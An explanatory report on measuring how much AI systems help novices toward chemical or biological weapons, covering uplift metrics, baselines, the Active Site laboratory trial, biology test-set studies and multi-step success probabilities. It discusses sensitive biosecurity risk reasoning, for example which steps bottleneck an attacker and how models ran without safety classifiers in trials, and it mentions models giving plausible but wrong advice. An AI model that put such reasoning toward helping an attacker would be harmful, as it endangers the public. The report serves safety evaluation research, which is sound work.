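# Measuring AI uplift for weapons of mass destruction: success probability, time, cost and expected harm

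## What an uplift figure compares

AI uplift is the change in an outcome that access to an AI system causes, relative to what the same people, or similar people, achieve without it. In research on weapons of mass destruction, the outcome is some step towards a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear (CBRN) weapon. The systems studied are mostly large language models, which power chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the worry is that one could help someone complete steps that would otherwise have stopped them. Uplift figures inform decisions about releasing models. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) records that several companies released new models in 2025 with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out meaningful help to novices seeking biological weapons.

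Uplift is counterfactual, meaning it depends on what would have happened to the same person without the AI. Researchers can't observe this directly, because someone who has done a task with the AI has experience when they try it again without it. They therefore randomly assign participants to a treatment group, which works with the AI, or a control group, which works without it and provides the baseline. If the groups are large enough, random assignment makes them similar on average in skill and patience, so the AI is the most likely explanation for any difference in results. Without random assignment, more motivated participants might choose the AI, and researchers would mistake the effect of their motivation for uplift.

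### People, tools, task and outcome

A claim of "2x uplift" cannot be interpreted without knowing whom the AI helped, which tools the comparison group had, what task both groups attempted and which outcome the researchers measured. It could mean that biology students finished a laboratory exercise 20% of the time instead of 10%, or that office workers' exam marks rose from 30 to 60. Statisticians call the fully specified quantity that a study sets out to estimate its estimand. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) recommends defining the estimand before collecting data, so that researchers cannot choose among several effects after seeing the results. The guidelines also include a template for stating findings, and a finding that does not fit it usually claims more than the study supports. The template states that, in this population and on this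 task, assignment to this form of AI access changed this outcome by this much, within this margin, compared with this alternative, over this period.

The word "uplift" does not by itself specify the comparison, because organizations use it differently. According to the same guidelines, the research institute RAND uses it for any gain in human performance from AI, Britain's AI Safety Institute ties it to bad actors and harmful tasks, and OpenAI has used it for changes between versions of a model, with no human user involved. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (2025), which reports a pilot at Los Alamos, calls the notion "not well defined" as a measurement. It proposes starting from an explicit risk model, an account of who might do what and how, and choosing the laboratory task to match.

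An uplift figure depends partly on who the participants are. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares, 2026) suggests that users with some university biology may gain more than complete novices, because they ask better questions and can judge the answers, while specialists mostly gain speed and breadth. The meaning of "non-expert" can vary even within one study. Amazon's *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) required participants in the biological scenarios to have completed at least one relevant college-level course, but set no minimum for the nuclear ones. Skill with AI also matters. One of the 16 practitioners interviewed for *RCTs for Frontier AI Governance* (Paskov, Wei and colleagues, 2026) expected little uplift in someone who had never used a chatbot,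 but thought the same person might succeed after six months of practice. Real attackers do not volunteer for studies, so students and professionals with different motives stand in for them.

Researchers should also state whether an uplift figure measures the effect of offering people the AI or the effect of using it. Some participants in a treatment group may barely touch the AI, so the effect of offering it can be much smaller. The effect of use seems more relevant to a determined attacker, who would presumably use whatever helped. Gupta and colleagues distinguish help with writing an attack plan from scratch (generative uplift) from help with improving an existing plan (revisionist uplift). They estimate generative uplift by comparing people who planned with the model against people who planned with a search engine. For revisionist uplift, one group planned without the model on the first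 day and revised with it on the second. No group came back to revise without the model, so the revisionist figure also includes any improvement that a second day's work would have brought anyway.

An uplift figure also depends on the task. Chan and colleagues contrast a set of digital biology tasks, on which novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as an internet-only group, with a trial in a physical laboratory, which found no significant gain in completed tasks. Both results can be right because they measure performance on different tasks.

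### Changing the baseline

The same test result can give different uplift figures, depending on the comparison group. Suppose that 40 of 100 novices finish a task with a new AI system. If 20 of 100 similar people finish it with ordinary internet search, the new system doubles the success rate. If the comparison group has last year's AI model instead and 32 finish, the ratio falls to 1.25. If the group can consult an expert and 50 finish, the ratio is 0.8, which means the new system helped less than the expert did.

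Paskov and colleagues found that controls varied across studies, from basic internet search to alternative software and human experts. The appropriate control depends on the decision being made. An internet-only control is suitable for measuring how much AI in general has changed a novice's abilities. A company about to release another model needs to know what it would add to the models already available. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) applies similar reasoning to employees who might misuse an unreleased model, and recommends experiments that compare it with publicly available models and other information sources.

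Comparing each model only with its predecessor can hide a large cumulative increase, which one of the practitioners called the "boiling frog" problem. If five generations each improve a novice's chances by a factor of 1.2, each step looks harmless, but together they multiply those chances by about 2.5. An internet-only control avoids this problem but is getting harder to maintain as AI spreads into everyday tools. For their laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, Hong and colleagues (2026) blocked language models on the control group's laptops and on the network.

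When the baseline is close to zero, a few points can change the ratio a lot, whatever tools the comparison group has. Imagine a test marked out of 100 on which ten people with a new model average 5 points and ten people with an older model average 0.5. The new model's users scored ten times as high. But if one of them earned 41 of the group's 50 points, the other nine averaged 1 point, and the ratio without that person is 2. The comparison also wouldn't show whether either model was more useful than a search engine.

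### One project, six outcomes

The choice of outcome can reverse the ranking of two AI systems, even when the people, tools and task are fixed. In an invented example, three groups of 100 people attempt the same long technical project, one with only the internet, one with the internet and AI system A, and one with the internet and AI system B.

| Outcome | Internet only | With A | With B | System that helps more |
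|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share who complete the project | 10% | 20% | 14% | A |
| Mean grade of written plans, out of 100 | 40 | 50 | 70 | B |
| Mean weeks to completion, completers only | 20 | 19 | 10 | B |
| Mean attempts, completers only | 5 | 3 | 6 | A |
| Mean spending per person | $10,000 | $6,000 | $12,000 | A |
| Expected harm per person, in arbitrary units | 1.09 | 1.19 | 3.11 | B |

Expected harm is the probability of each outcome multiplied by its severity, summed over the outcomes. For example, a completed project might end in a small event, with severity 1, or a large one, with severity 100. In the internet-only group, 9 of 100 people reach the small event and 1 reaches the large one, so expected harm is 0.09 × 1 + 0.01 × 100 = 1.09. With A, the counts are 19 and 1, which gives 1.19. With B, they are 11 and 3, which gives 3.11, and the two additional large events account for 2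 of that total.

A doubles the chance of success but raises expected harm by only 9%, whereas B raises the chance of success by a factor of 1.4 and nearly triples expected harm. A developer would worry about B if they looked only at plan grades, and about A if they looked only at completion. People using B work faster, but they spend more money and make more attempts than they would without it.

The last row depends on severities that the trial could not observe and analysts have to supply. Their choice can change the ranking. If the large event has a severity of 3 instead of 100, A ranks slightly higher, at 0.22 against 0.20. A figure per person also doesn't account for how many people would try.

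### Test questions, written plans and laboratory work

The evidence for these quantities comes from test questions, graded written plans and work in a physical laboratory. With test questions, researchers can see whether answers are right, but must infer that right answers would lead to a workable plan and then to competent work. Ho and Berg (2025), in *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk of developing bioweapons?*, regard a low score by a model as a good sign that it adds little risk, and a high score as ambiguous. Many such tests involve no user. On one virology test that Chan and colleagues cite, the leading model scored 43.8% and specialist virologists 22.1%, which compares a model with experts but doesn't measure uplift. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) does include human participants, with 10 from non-scientific backgrounds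 on the written questions and 47 with scientific and programming backgrounds on the coding tasks. In a graded-plan study, experts mark a written plan, and researchers must infer whether its author could carry it out. In laboratory trials, researchers can watch people attempt the physical work, as Hong and colleagues did with 153 novices over eight weeks. They must still infer from harmless stand-in tasks to a weapon, and from a supplied laboratory to one that an attacker would have to assemble. Ho and Berg point out that a ready-made laboratory or an easy stand-in task can exaggerate uplift, while a short trial with less motivated participants can understate it.

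Chan and colleagues conclude that estimates from such different studies should not be compared directly. That seems right, and it applies even when the ratios look similar.

### The framework of Vaccaro and colleagues

In *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026) make the general case for measuring people as well as models. They define harmful capability uplift as the marginal increase in a user's ability to cause harm with an AI model, beyond what conventional tools allow. They argue that standard tests miss this uplift. Benchmarks examine the model in isolation, and human raters judge its outputs as outside observers. Red-teaming, in which testers try to coax harmful material out of a model, tends to end once the material appears, so it doesn't show whether a user could do anything with the material or could have found it through a search engine.

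Their minimum design has three conditions: people alone with ordinary tools, the AI alone, and people with the AI. The main metric is the ratio U = HAI / H, the performance of people with AI divided by that of people without it. A second ratio, S = HAI / max(H, AI), compares the performance of people with AI to that of people alone or the AI alone, whichever is better. If people alone score 20, the AI alone 60 and people with the AI 50, then U is 2.5 and S is about 0.83. The AI more than doubled the users' score, but they would have scored higher by copying its answer. A study without the AI-alone condition could not detect that shortfall.

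A ratio of scores depends on where the scale puts zero. If everyone gets 20 extra marks, a rise from 20 to 40 becomes a rise from 40 to 60, and U falls from 2 to 1.5 although nobody's ability has changed. The ratio is therefore less comparable across tasks and measures than Vaccaro and colleagues suggest when they recommend it partly because it has no units. When nobody in the control group succeeds, U is infinite, which they treat as a sign of a new capability that deserves the closest scrutiny. In small studies this can happen by chance. If the true success rate without AI were 20%, a control group of ten would still have no successes about one time in nine.

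Researchers using the framework should specify in advance, among other things, participants' familiarity with the model and any training they receive, the software tools around the model, the computing power it may use for each answer, any specialised further training of the model, and users' opportunity to learn through repeated sessions. They should also name the smallest effect that would matter for safety and recruit enough people to detect it. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of U ≥ 5, which on a scale capped at 100% is possible only if the baseline is 20% or lower.

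Ethics and security rule out testing the real task, so studies use a safe proxy. The hardest requirement to meet is Vaccaro and colleagues' call for evidence that results on the proxy predict results on similar tasks. They suggest that the proxy should explain more than a quarter of the variation in those results (an out-of-sample R² above 0.25), which could leave nearly three-quarters unexplained. Researchers would still have to extrapolate from the similar tasks to the dangerous one.

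Because human trials can take months and new models arrive far faster, the paper proposes forecasting U for a new model from its benchmark scores, using a regression fitted to past trials. Human studies would be kept for spot checks and for forecasts that cross a preset limit. The regression needs a set of comparable trials, which does not yet exist. The paper's review lists nine public evaluations of AI help with harmful tasks, one of them in cybersecurity. Four did not report the results needed to calculate a ratio, and four did not disclose how many people took part. The ratios it could tabulate range from 0.94 to 2.5, and only one of the nine evaluations had published its data.

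## The chance of success in relative and absolute terms

When each participant either succeeds or fails, researchers can express uplift as absolute uplift, relative uplift or an odds ratio. Relative uplift is Vaccaro and colleagues' ratio U, applied to success rates. A result from the laboratory trial in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* shows how to calculate all three. One of the trial's tasks was cell culture, which means keeping human cells alive and growing over several generations.

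| Cell culture | Succeeded | Failed | Total | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Internet and AI | 53 | 24 | 77 | 68.8% |
| Internet only | 42 | 34 | 76 | 55.3% |

Write p₁ for the success rate with AI and p₀ for the success rate without it. Then:

- Absolute uplift, or the risk difference, is p₁ − p₀ = 53/77 − 42/76 = 13.6 percentage points.
- Relative uplift, or the risk ratio, is p₁ / p₀ = (53/77) / (42/76) = 1.25.
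- The odds ratio is [p₁ / (1 − p₁)] / [p₀ / (1 − p₀)] = (53/24) / (42/34) = 1.79.

The word "risk" comes from medicine, where the outcome is usually bad, but here it means the chance of success. Odds are the number of successes for every failure, which was about 2.2 with AI and about 1.2 without it.

A journalist could correctly report from this table that AI helped 14 more people in every hundred succeed, made success 25% more likely, or raised the odds of success by 79%. But a reader who took the last figure to mean that success became 79% more likely would expect 99% of the AI group to have succeeded, when 69% did.

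### How the baseline changes each number

The same odds ratio can describe a tiny change or a large one, depending on how often people succeed without AI. To find the success rate that an odds ratio (OR) implies, use p₁ = OR × p₀ / (1 − p₀ + OR × p₀). An odds ratio of 3 gives these results:

| Success without AI | Success with AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.3% | 0.2 points | 2.99 |
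| 1% | 2.9% | 1.9 points | 2.94 |
| 10% | 25% | 15 points | 2.50 |
| 50% | 75% | 25 points | 1.50 |
| 90% | 96.4% | 6.4 points | 1.07 |

When success is rare, the odds of success almost equal its probability, so the odds ratio is close to the relative uplift. As the baseline rises, the two measures differ more, and the maximum possible relative uplift falls because success cannot exceed 100%. From the cell culture baseline of 55.3%, even a perfect AI could only have raised success by a factor of 1.81. Researchers who choose an easy task therefore cannot find a large relative uplift.

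The baseline matters most when analysts apply a result to people outside the study. Suppose an analyst applies the cell culture result to people who would succeed only 1% of the time without AI. Adding 13.6 points gives a success rate of 14.6%. Multiplying the rate by 1.25 gives 1.25%, and multiplying the odds by 1.79 gives 1.8%. The highest answer is nearly twelve times the lowest, and the analyst can't determine from a study at a single baseline which measure would stay constant at other baselines.

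### When each measure is useful

Absolute uplift is the right number for counting additional successes. If 1,000 people attempt a task and AI raises their chance of success from 1% to 2.9%, about 19 more succeed. The reciprocal of absolute uplift is the number of people who would have to use AI for one more to succeed, about 52 in this example and about 7 for cell culture. A small absolute uplift can look negligible even when the outcome is catastrophic. A rise from 0.1% to 0.3% is only 0.2 percentage points, but among 1,000 attempts it means three successes instead of one.

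Relative uplift is useful for updating an existing estimate of risk. If AI doubles the chance that an attempt succeeds, and the number of attempts and the severity of the results stay the same, expected harm doubles too. But the ratio alone doesn't show whether the chance rose from 1% to 2% or from one in a million to two in a million. The ratio also depends on whether researchers count successes or failures. If the chance of success rises from 90% to 95%, it grows by a factor of only 1.06, while the chance of failure halves.

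The odds ratio avoids that asymmetry, because counting failures instead of successes gives its reciprocal. It also never implies a probability above 100%. For these reasons statisticians use it in logistic regression, a method that can adjust for differences in participants' skill or in the difficulty of questions. However, the odds ratio is harder to interpret, and adjusting for such differences can change its value. If half of a group has a 10% chance of success without AI and the other half has a 90% chance, AI that triples everyone's odds raises those chances to 25% and 96.4%. The success rate of the whole group rises from 50% to 60.7%, an odds ratio of only 1.55. An adjusted odds ratio of 3 and an unadjusted one of 1.55 can therefore both be correct for the same people.

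The simplest remedy is to publish the number of successes and participants in each group, from which readers can calculate whichever measure they need.

### The Active Site trial

By early 2025, OpenAI's model o3 had outscored 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but nobody knew how much a model with such scores would help a novice at a laboratory bench, according to a member of the trial team writing for METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems. The research non-profit Active Site ran the trial to find out.

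The trial ran in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from 26 June to 22 August 2025. Over 39 four-hour sessions, 153 people worked alone on five tasks. Of the participants, 81% were undergraduates, half came from biological fields, and nobody had more than two weeks of hands-on experience in the main techniques. Everyone took a four-hour course in using chatbots. An independent statistician then randomly assigned 77 people to the AI group and 76 to the internet-only group.

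The AI group had the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, including two that came out during the trial. The models ran without their safety classifiers, the filters that block dangerous requests. The control group had search engines, YouTube, online textbooks and scientific papers. Neither group could send emails or post questions on forums, so both lacked human help that a novice outside the study might find. Four people in the control group later reported occasional use of AI, but excluding them did not change the conclusions.

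Participants received objectives without instructions and had to pick their materials from an inventory that included irrelevant ones. They could attempt each task as often as they liked. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group had produced them.

Hong and colleagues registered their main outcome in advance as success at all three "core" tasks: cell culture, molecular cloning (assembling pieces of DNA) and virus production (using a harmless virus). Together these tasks model making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The remaining tasks were micropipetting (measuring small volumes of liquid accurately) and measuring the amount of RNA in a sample.

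Participants who completed the "core sequence" showed three skills, but they did not take one project from beginning to end. They did the tasks separately, and the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task, so nobody had to use the product of their own cloning work. They also had a fully equipped laboratory.

The table gives the results for everyone assigned to a group, with 95% confidence intervals in brackets. The odds ratios follow from the counts.

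| Outcome | Internet only | Internet and AI | Absolute uplift, in points | Relative uplift | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All three core tasks | 5/76 (6.6%) | 4/77 (5.2%) | −1.4 (−9.9 to 6.9) | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | 0.78 |
| Micropipetting | 59/76 (77.6%) | 63/77 (81.8%) | 4.2 (−8.6 to 16.9) | 1.05 (0.89 to 1.25) | 1.30 |
| Cell culture | 42/76 (55.3%) | 53/77 (68.8%) | 13.6 (−1.8 to 28.1) | 1.25 (0.97 to 1.62) | 1.79 |
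| Molecular cloning | 14/76 (18.4%) | 12/77 (15.6%) | −2.8 (−14.9 to 9.2) | 0.85 (0.42 to 1.69) | 0.82 |
| Virus production | 9/76 (11.8%) | 14/77 (18.2%) | 6.3 (−5.2 to 17.8) | 1.54 (0.72 to 3.29) | 1.65 |
| RNA measurement | 5/76 (6.6%) | 8/77 (10.4%) | 3.8 (−5.6 to 13.4) | 1.58 (0.57 to 4.43) | 1.65 |

None of these differences was statistically significant. The result for the core tasks surprised many specialists. Experts and experienced forecasters surveyed for a companion study had predicted success rates of 12% without AI and 27% with it, a relative uplift of 2.25.

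The core result is also fragile because, as Active Site points out, so few people completed all three tasks that one or two lucky participants could swing the comparison. Two more completions in the AI group would have changed the relative uplift from 0.79 to 1.18, whereas two more successes in cell culture would have moved that ratio only from 1.25 to 1.29. The trial therefore gives little reason to think that AI made novices worse at the core sequence, especially since the AI group got further through most of the intermediate steps.

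The core result rests on nine completions, and how much uplift it rules out depends on the measure. In absolute terms, the interval extends to about 7 additional completions per hundred people, which sounds like a fairly tight limit. In relative terms, it extends to a factor of 2.62, which would worry many people who set safety policy.

Where AI helped most also depends on the measure. RNA measurement shows the largest relative uplift, while cell culture has the largest absolute uplift and odds ratio. The intervals are too wide to put much weight on either ranking.

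The success rates also depend on where the researchers set the pass mark. After the trial ended, but before they knew who had been in which group, they lowered the mark for virus production to a fifth of its original level because participants had received too little material to reach the first mark reliably. The change applied to both groups, so it doesn't favour AI, but a different mark could have produced different baselines and therefore different ratios.

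### Everyone assigned and full attenders

The conclusion about cell culture changed when Hong and colleagues analyzed only the 128 people who met the attendance requirement, normally at least 35 of the 39 sessions.

| People analysed | Internet only | Internet and AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift | P-value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone assigned (153) | 42/76 (55.3%) | 53/77 (68.8%) | 13.6 points | 1.25 | 0.059 |
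| Full attenders (128) | 40/64 (62.5%) | 51/64 (79.7%) | 17.2 points | 1.28 | 0.025 |

The P-value here is the probability of a difference at least this large in AI's favour if AI had no effect. The researchers had set 0.05 as their threshold for statistical significance, so the result for full attenders is significant and the result for everyone is not.

The 25 people left out were 12 from the control group and 13 from the AI group. The counts imply that only two of them in each group had succeeded at cell culture, so leaving out all 25 removes 10 failures from the control group and 11 from the AI group. Because the AI group had fewer failures to begin with, its success rate rises more, by 10.9 percentage points, compared with 7.2 for the control group. People who stopped coming had little opportunity to benefit from AI, and including them narrows the gap between the groups' success rates.

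The analysis of everyone estimates the effect of offering AI. It preserves the random assignment, so the researchers made it their main analysis. The analysis of full attenders comes closer to the effect on a persistent attacker, but attendance happens after assignment, so AI could influence it. If chatbots kept struggling participants from quitting, for example, the AI group's attenders would include more weak participants than the control group's, and the comparison would understate uplift. It would overstate uplift if chatbots frustrated such people into leaving.

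The two groups lost nearly the same number of people, and those who remained had similar backgrounds, so a large bias seems unlikely. The results for everyone and for full attenders also differ less than the P-values suggest. The interval for absolute uplift runs from −1.8 to 28.1 percentage points for everyone and from 1.5 to 31.8 for full attenders. These ranges are nearly the same, though only the first includes zero.

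A participant who came every day but ignored the chatbots still counts as a full attender, so full attendance doesn't mean full use of AI. Chatbot use in the AI group ranged from almost nothing to 1.4 million tokens, the word fragments in which developers measure text.

### Accuracy on biology test sets

Novices gained much more from AI on test questions. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang and colleagues used eight sets of biology problems, some with written questions and others with coding tasks. The ten non-scientists who answered the written questions alternated between working with AI and without it, while the 47 people on the coding tasks each worked either with AI or without it. Most written questions had a 90-minute limit, and the longest coding task allowed up to 13 hours.

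Zhang and colleagues' main finding is that novices with AI were "4.16× more accurate" than those without, with a 95% interval from 2.63 to 6.87. This figure is almost certainly an odds ratio, although Chan and colleagues repeat it as a ratio of accuracies. Zhang and colleagues label the interval as one for an odds ratio, and they report that adjusted accuracy rose from about 5% to over 17%. Multiplying a baseline accuracy of 5% by 4.16 would give 20.8%, while multiplying the odds by 4.16 gives 18.0%, which fits the reported accuracy much better.

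On the rounded figures, novices with AI were about 3.4 times as accurate as those without it, an absolute gain of about 12 percentage points. From a baseline of 5%, the ends of the interval correspond to accuracies of about 12% and 27%. The effect is large, but most answers were wrong even with AI. The scoring was strict, since several sets required participants to select every correct statement in a list, and an answer with one mistake earned nothing.

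The average conceals large differences between test sets. These are the mean scores for four of the tests, as percentages of the maximum:

| Test | Internet only | Internet and AI | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Virology Capabilities Test | 5.1% | 27.7% | 22.6 points | 5.4 |
| Human Pathogen Capabilities Test | 10.4% | 41.3% | 30.9 points | 4.0 |
| One coding task on DNA fragments | 16.7% | 77.8% | 61.1 points | 4.7 |
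| Long-Form Virology | 58.2% | 53.4% | −4.8 points | 0.92 |

Zhang and colleagues describe the gap on the pathogen test as even larger than the gap on the virology test. It is larger in points, but the ratio is larger on the virology test because its baseline is half as high. On another coding task both groups scored zero, so absolute uplift was zero and relative uplift was undefined.

The exception, Long-Form Virology, shows how the researchers' choices can affect the baseline. The researchers gave both groups the key scientific paper for the problem, and suspect that this made the task a test of reading rather than of searching the literature. They also accidentally left out part of the instructions that human participants needed. The lack of uplift on this task is therefore only weak evidence that AI can't help with long problems.

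The large gains also warrant caution. The answers to the written questions came from only ten people, far fewer than the number of questions. Some participants had tested language models or written prompts for them, which could make them better at using AI than typical novices. Alternating the conditions balances differences in ability, but participants knew when they had AI and were paid by the hour with no bonus for good answers, so they may have tried less hard when they had to search by themselves.

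On the virology test, novices with AI scored 27.7% and experts without AI scored 22.2%. This comparison also needs care, because the novices had up to 90 minutes for each question, while the experts had 15 to 30.

### Why the two studies differ

Participants in both studies used models from the same period, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models does not explain the difference.

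Part of the contrast comes from the choice of measure. An odds ratio of 4.16 on test questions looks far larger than a relative uplift of 1.25 in cell culture, but the absolute gains are about 12 and 13.6 percentage points, from baselines of about 5% and 55%. A reader therefore can't judge the size of the disagreement from the two ratios. The similar absolute gains don't mean that the studies agree, since one counts correct answers and the other counts successful people, and the cell culture result is compatible with no effect.

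A correct answer finishes a test task, but laboratory participants also had to recognise good advice, carry it out by hand and notice when something had gone wrong. Both groups, with and without AI, had eight weeks to learn from their mistakes. Both named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single chatbot, perhaps because a video can demonstrate a technique that is hard to describe in text. A control group that can practise and watch demonstrations for weeks is harder to outperform than one with 90 minutes and a search engine.

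This explanation relies on tacit knowledge, the practical know-how that people usually gain by doing something or watching others do it. It fits cell culture less well than one might expect. More than half of the internet-only group managed cell culture without a mentor, although scientists often think beginners need one to learn it. Jia, Bostock and Mak argue in *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier*, based on their own and colleagues' laboratory experience, that biosecurity professionals risk relying too heavily on novices' lack of practice. The cell culture baseline supports them for one basic skill, but only 6.6% completed all three core tasks, which suggests that needing several skills together remains a serious obstacle, at least within eight weeks.

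Wrong advice from the models was another obstacle. Hindustan Times' *How AI tools could enable bioterrorism* quotes Joe Torres, a senior author of the trial, saying the models would often "rapidly produce answers that looked plausible but were wrong". For example, in molecular cloning, where participants had to choose the right DNA fragments and chemicals, the AI group submitted its first requests for materials sooner than the control group but did not arrive at the correct materials any more often.

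In November 2026, researchers from the biosecurity non-profit SecureBio and from RAND published *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, an analysis of the trial participants' conversations with the chatbots. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans report that the models often gave incorrect advice, and conclude that a lack of tacit knowledge was not the only barrier. In their example, a model from mid-2025 recommends the wrong DNA fragments and the wrong assembly method, while a model from 2026 gets both right.

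If wrong advice held the AI group back, the trial's success rates may already be out of date, because a newer model could give better advice without any improvement in novices' manual skills. The analysis makes this plausible, especially for cloning, but it can't show how many more people would have succeeded with better advice. Some who received wrong advice would have failed at a later stage anyway, and others might not have followed better advice. SecureBio researchers also helped produce the study of test questions and wrote the argument against relying on tacit knowledge, so the three sources of concern are not independent.

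Participants' skill in using AI may also explain some of the gap. In the trial, 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although a photograph might have helped a chatbot diagnose a problem. But heavier users did not clearly do better. For cell culture, the odds ratio associated with a one-standard-deviation increase in chatbot use was 1.39, with an interval from 0.71 to 2.73. Participants chose how much to use the chatbots, though, and some may have used them more because they were struggling.

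Novices with AI did worse than AI alone on test questions too. Zhang and colleagues found that novices with AI scored 25.3% on a set of molecular biology questions, while the best model alone scored 49.2%. Models have improved since then. According to Hindustan Times, the latest ones score between 55% and 61% on the Virology Capabilities Test without human help. Neither study shows how much that improvement would help a novice in a laboratory. Active Site intends to repeat its trial as models change, but no randomised laboratory trial of novices using 2026 models appears to have been published by early November 2026.

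## Partial progress and chains of steps

A laboratory task matters to weapons risk mainly as one step in a longer project. The project succeeds only if every required step does, so AI that helps a great deal with one step may barely change the chance of end-to-end success.

### Multiplying the steps

If steps are independent, success at one doesn't change the chance of success at another. The probability of completing all n steps is then the product of the separate probabilities:

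P = p₁ × p₂ × … × pₙ

Olvera, in *AI Can Help Plan a Bioweapon. Building One is Still Hard*, gives the example of seven steps, each with a 50% chance of success. The chance of completing all seven is 1/128, or about 0.8%, and Olvera concludes that an unskilled attacker's chances would stay extremely low even with AI help on some steps. If AI made one step certain, the overall chance would double to about 1.6%, a relative uplift of 2 but an absolute uplift of only 0.8 percentage points. Olvera's conclusion depends on AI helping with few steps. Raising all seven from 50% to 70% gives an overall chance of 8.2%, more than ten times the original figure, although each step improved by a factor of only 1.4.

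Relative uplifts multiply, as probabilities do. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* pools all the laboratory tasks in a statistical model and estimates a relative uplift of about 1.4 on a "typical" task. If AI had that effect on each of three independent steps, it would raise end-to-end success by a factor of about 2.7. The uncertainty also compounds. The model's 95% interval for one task is 0.74 to 2.62, so the combined factor would be 0.4 if all three steps were at the bottom of that range and 18 if all three were at the top.

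If AI can't help with one step, the chance of completing the whole chain can't exceed the chance of completing that step. Suppose three steps have a 50% chance each and a fourth has a 5% chance, so end-to-end success is about 0.6%. AI that made the first three steps certain would raise this to 5%, an eightfold increase. The difficulty of the remaining step is therefore a good reason to expect a low chance of success, but not low relative uplift.

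### Testing the independence assumption

The Active Site trial had three core tasks, so its results can be used to test whether success on one task is independent of success on the others. The first row below shows the product of each group's success rates at cell culture, molecular cloning and virus production.

| Completing all three core tasks | Internet only | Internet and AI |
|---|---|---|
| Predicted if all three are independent | 1.2% | 2.0% |
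| Predicted if only cloning is independent of the others | 2.2% | 2.8% |
| Observed | 6.6% | 5.2% |

If the tasks were fully independent, we would expect between two and three completions in the whole trial, but there were nine. Part of the gap arises because the trial required participants to succeed at cell culture before they could attempt virus production. Everyone who produced the virus had therefore already passed the first task, so multiplying by the cell culture rate counts that step twice. Correcting for this, as in the second row, raises the expected number to only about four.

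The formula that always holds uses conditional probabilities, which are the chances of passing each step among those who have passed the earlier ones:

P = P(step 1) × P(step 2, given step 1) × P(step 3, given steps 1 and 2) × …

Among those who passed cell culture, 9 of 42 people in the internet-only group and 14 of 53 in the AI group produced the virus. The relative uplift of 1.54 for virus production is therefore the product of 1.25 at cell culture and 1.23 at the step after it. Multiplying the published ratios for the two tasks would count the cell culture gain twice. The 1.23 is less reliable than the 1.25 because it covers only people who passed cell culture, and AI could have affected who passed. The comparison of full attenders has the same kind of problem.

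Differences in skill and persistence probably explain much of the remaining gap. Of the nine people in the internet-only group who produced the virus, five also completed cloning, compared with 14 of all 76 people in the group. Hong and colleagues found that a model that gave each participant an overall skill level predicted results better than one that treated participants as interchangeable. People who stopped coming also tended to fail several tasks. Nine completions are too few to measure the correlation between tasks precisely, but success on one task does not appear to be independent of success on another.

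### How correlation changes the product

This example again has seven steps, each with an average success rate of 50%, and half of the people are more skilled than the other half. Each person's results are independent from step to step.

| Success rate per step in each half | Complete all seven | Complete all seven if AI makes one step certain | Absolute uplift | Relative uplift |
|---|---|---|---|---|
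| 50% and 50% | 0.8% | 1.6% | 0.8 points | 2.00 |
| 70% and 30% | 4.1% | 5.9% | 1.8 points | 1.43 |
| 90% and 10% | 23.9% | 26.6% | 2.7 points | 1.11 |

A study that tested each step on different people would measure a 50% success rate at every step and could not distinguish these three populations, although their end-to-end success differs by a factor of about 30. As skill becomes more unequal, the same help produces more additional successes but a smaller proportional increase, because most people who could pass the other six steps would have passed the seventh without AI.

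In the extreme case, a single hidden factor decides whether both of two steps succeed. *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), a mathematical study of tests for AI agents, shows that if each step has a chance r of success, the chance that both succeed is then r, instead of the r² for independent steps. If r is 10%, the joint chance is 10% instead of 1%.

Hong and colleagues allowed for correlation when they planned the size of their trial. For two steps with correlation ρ, the chance of passing both is:

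P(both) = p₁p₂ + ρ√[p₁(1 − p₁)p₂(1 − p₂)]

Based on pilot simulations, the researchers expected success rates without AI of 53% for cell culture, 58.5% for cloning and 42% for virus production. If success at each task were independent, the chance of succeeding at all three would be 13.0%. They assumed a correlation of 0.40 between cell culture and virus production, which raises that chance to 18.8%. For the AI group, they expected 40.4%, compared with 31.2% under independence. The correlation increased the expected success of both groups but lowered the expected relative uplift from 2.4 to 2.1.

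### Carried errors, retries and detours

Multiplying the success rates of the steps gives too high a figure when errors carry forward. Someone can appear to pass a step while leaving a flaw that ruins a later one, and Olvera notes that people who skip a check may discover the failure three steps later. If one in five apparent successes in the seven-step example hid such a flaw, the chance of overall success would fall from 0.8% to about 0.2%. The Active Site trial could not detect this effect between cloning and virus production, because the researchers supplied the DNA for the virus task. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues raise the same problem for AI agents, whose success rate from a prepared starting point may not match their rate from a point they reached themselves.

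Retries raise the chance of completing the whole chain. Two independent tries at each of the seven steps raise the chance per step from 50% to 75% and the total from 0.8% to 13%, provided that a failure doesn't destroy earlier work. A second route around a difficult step helps in the same way.

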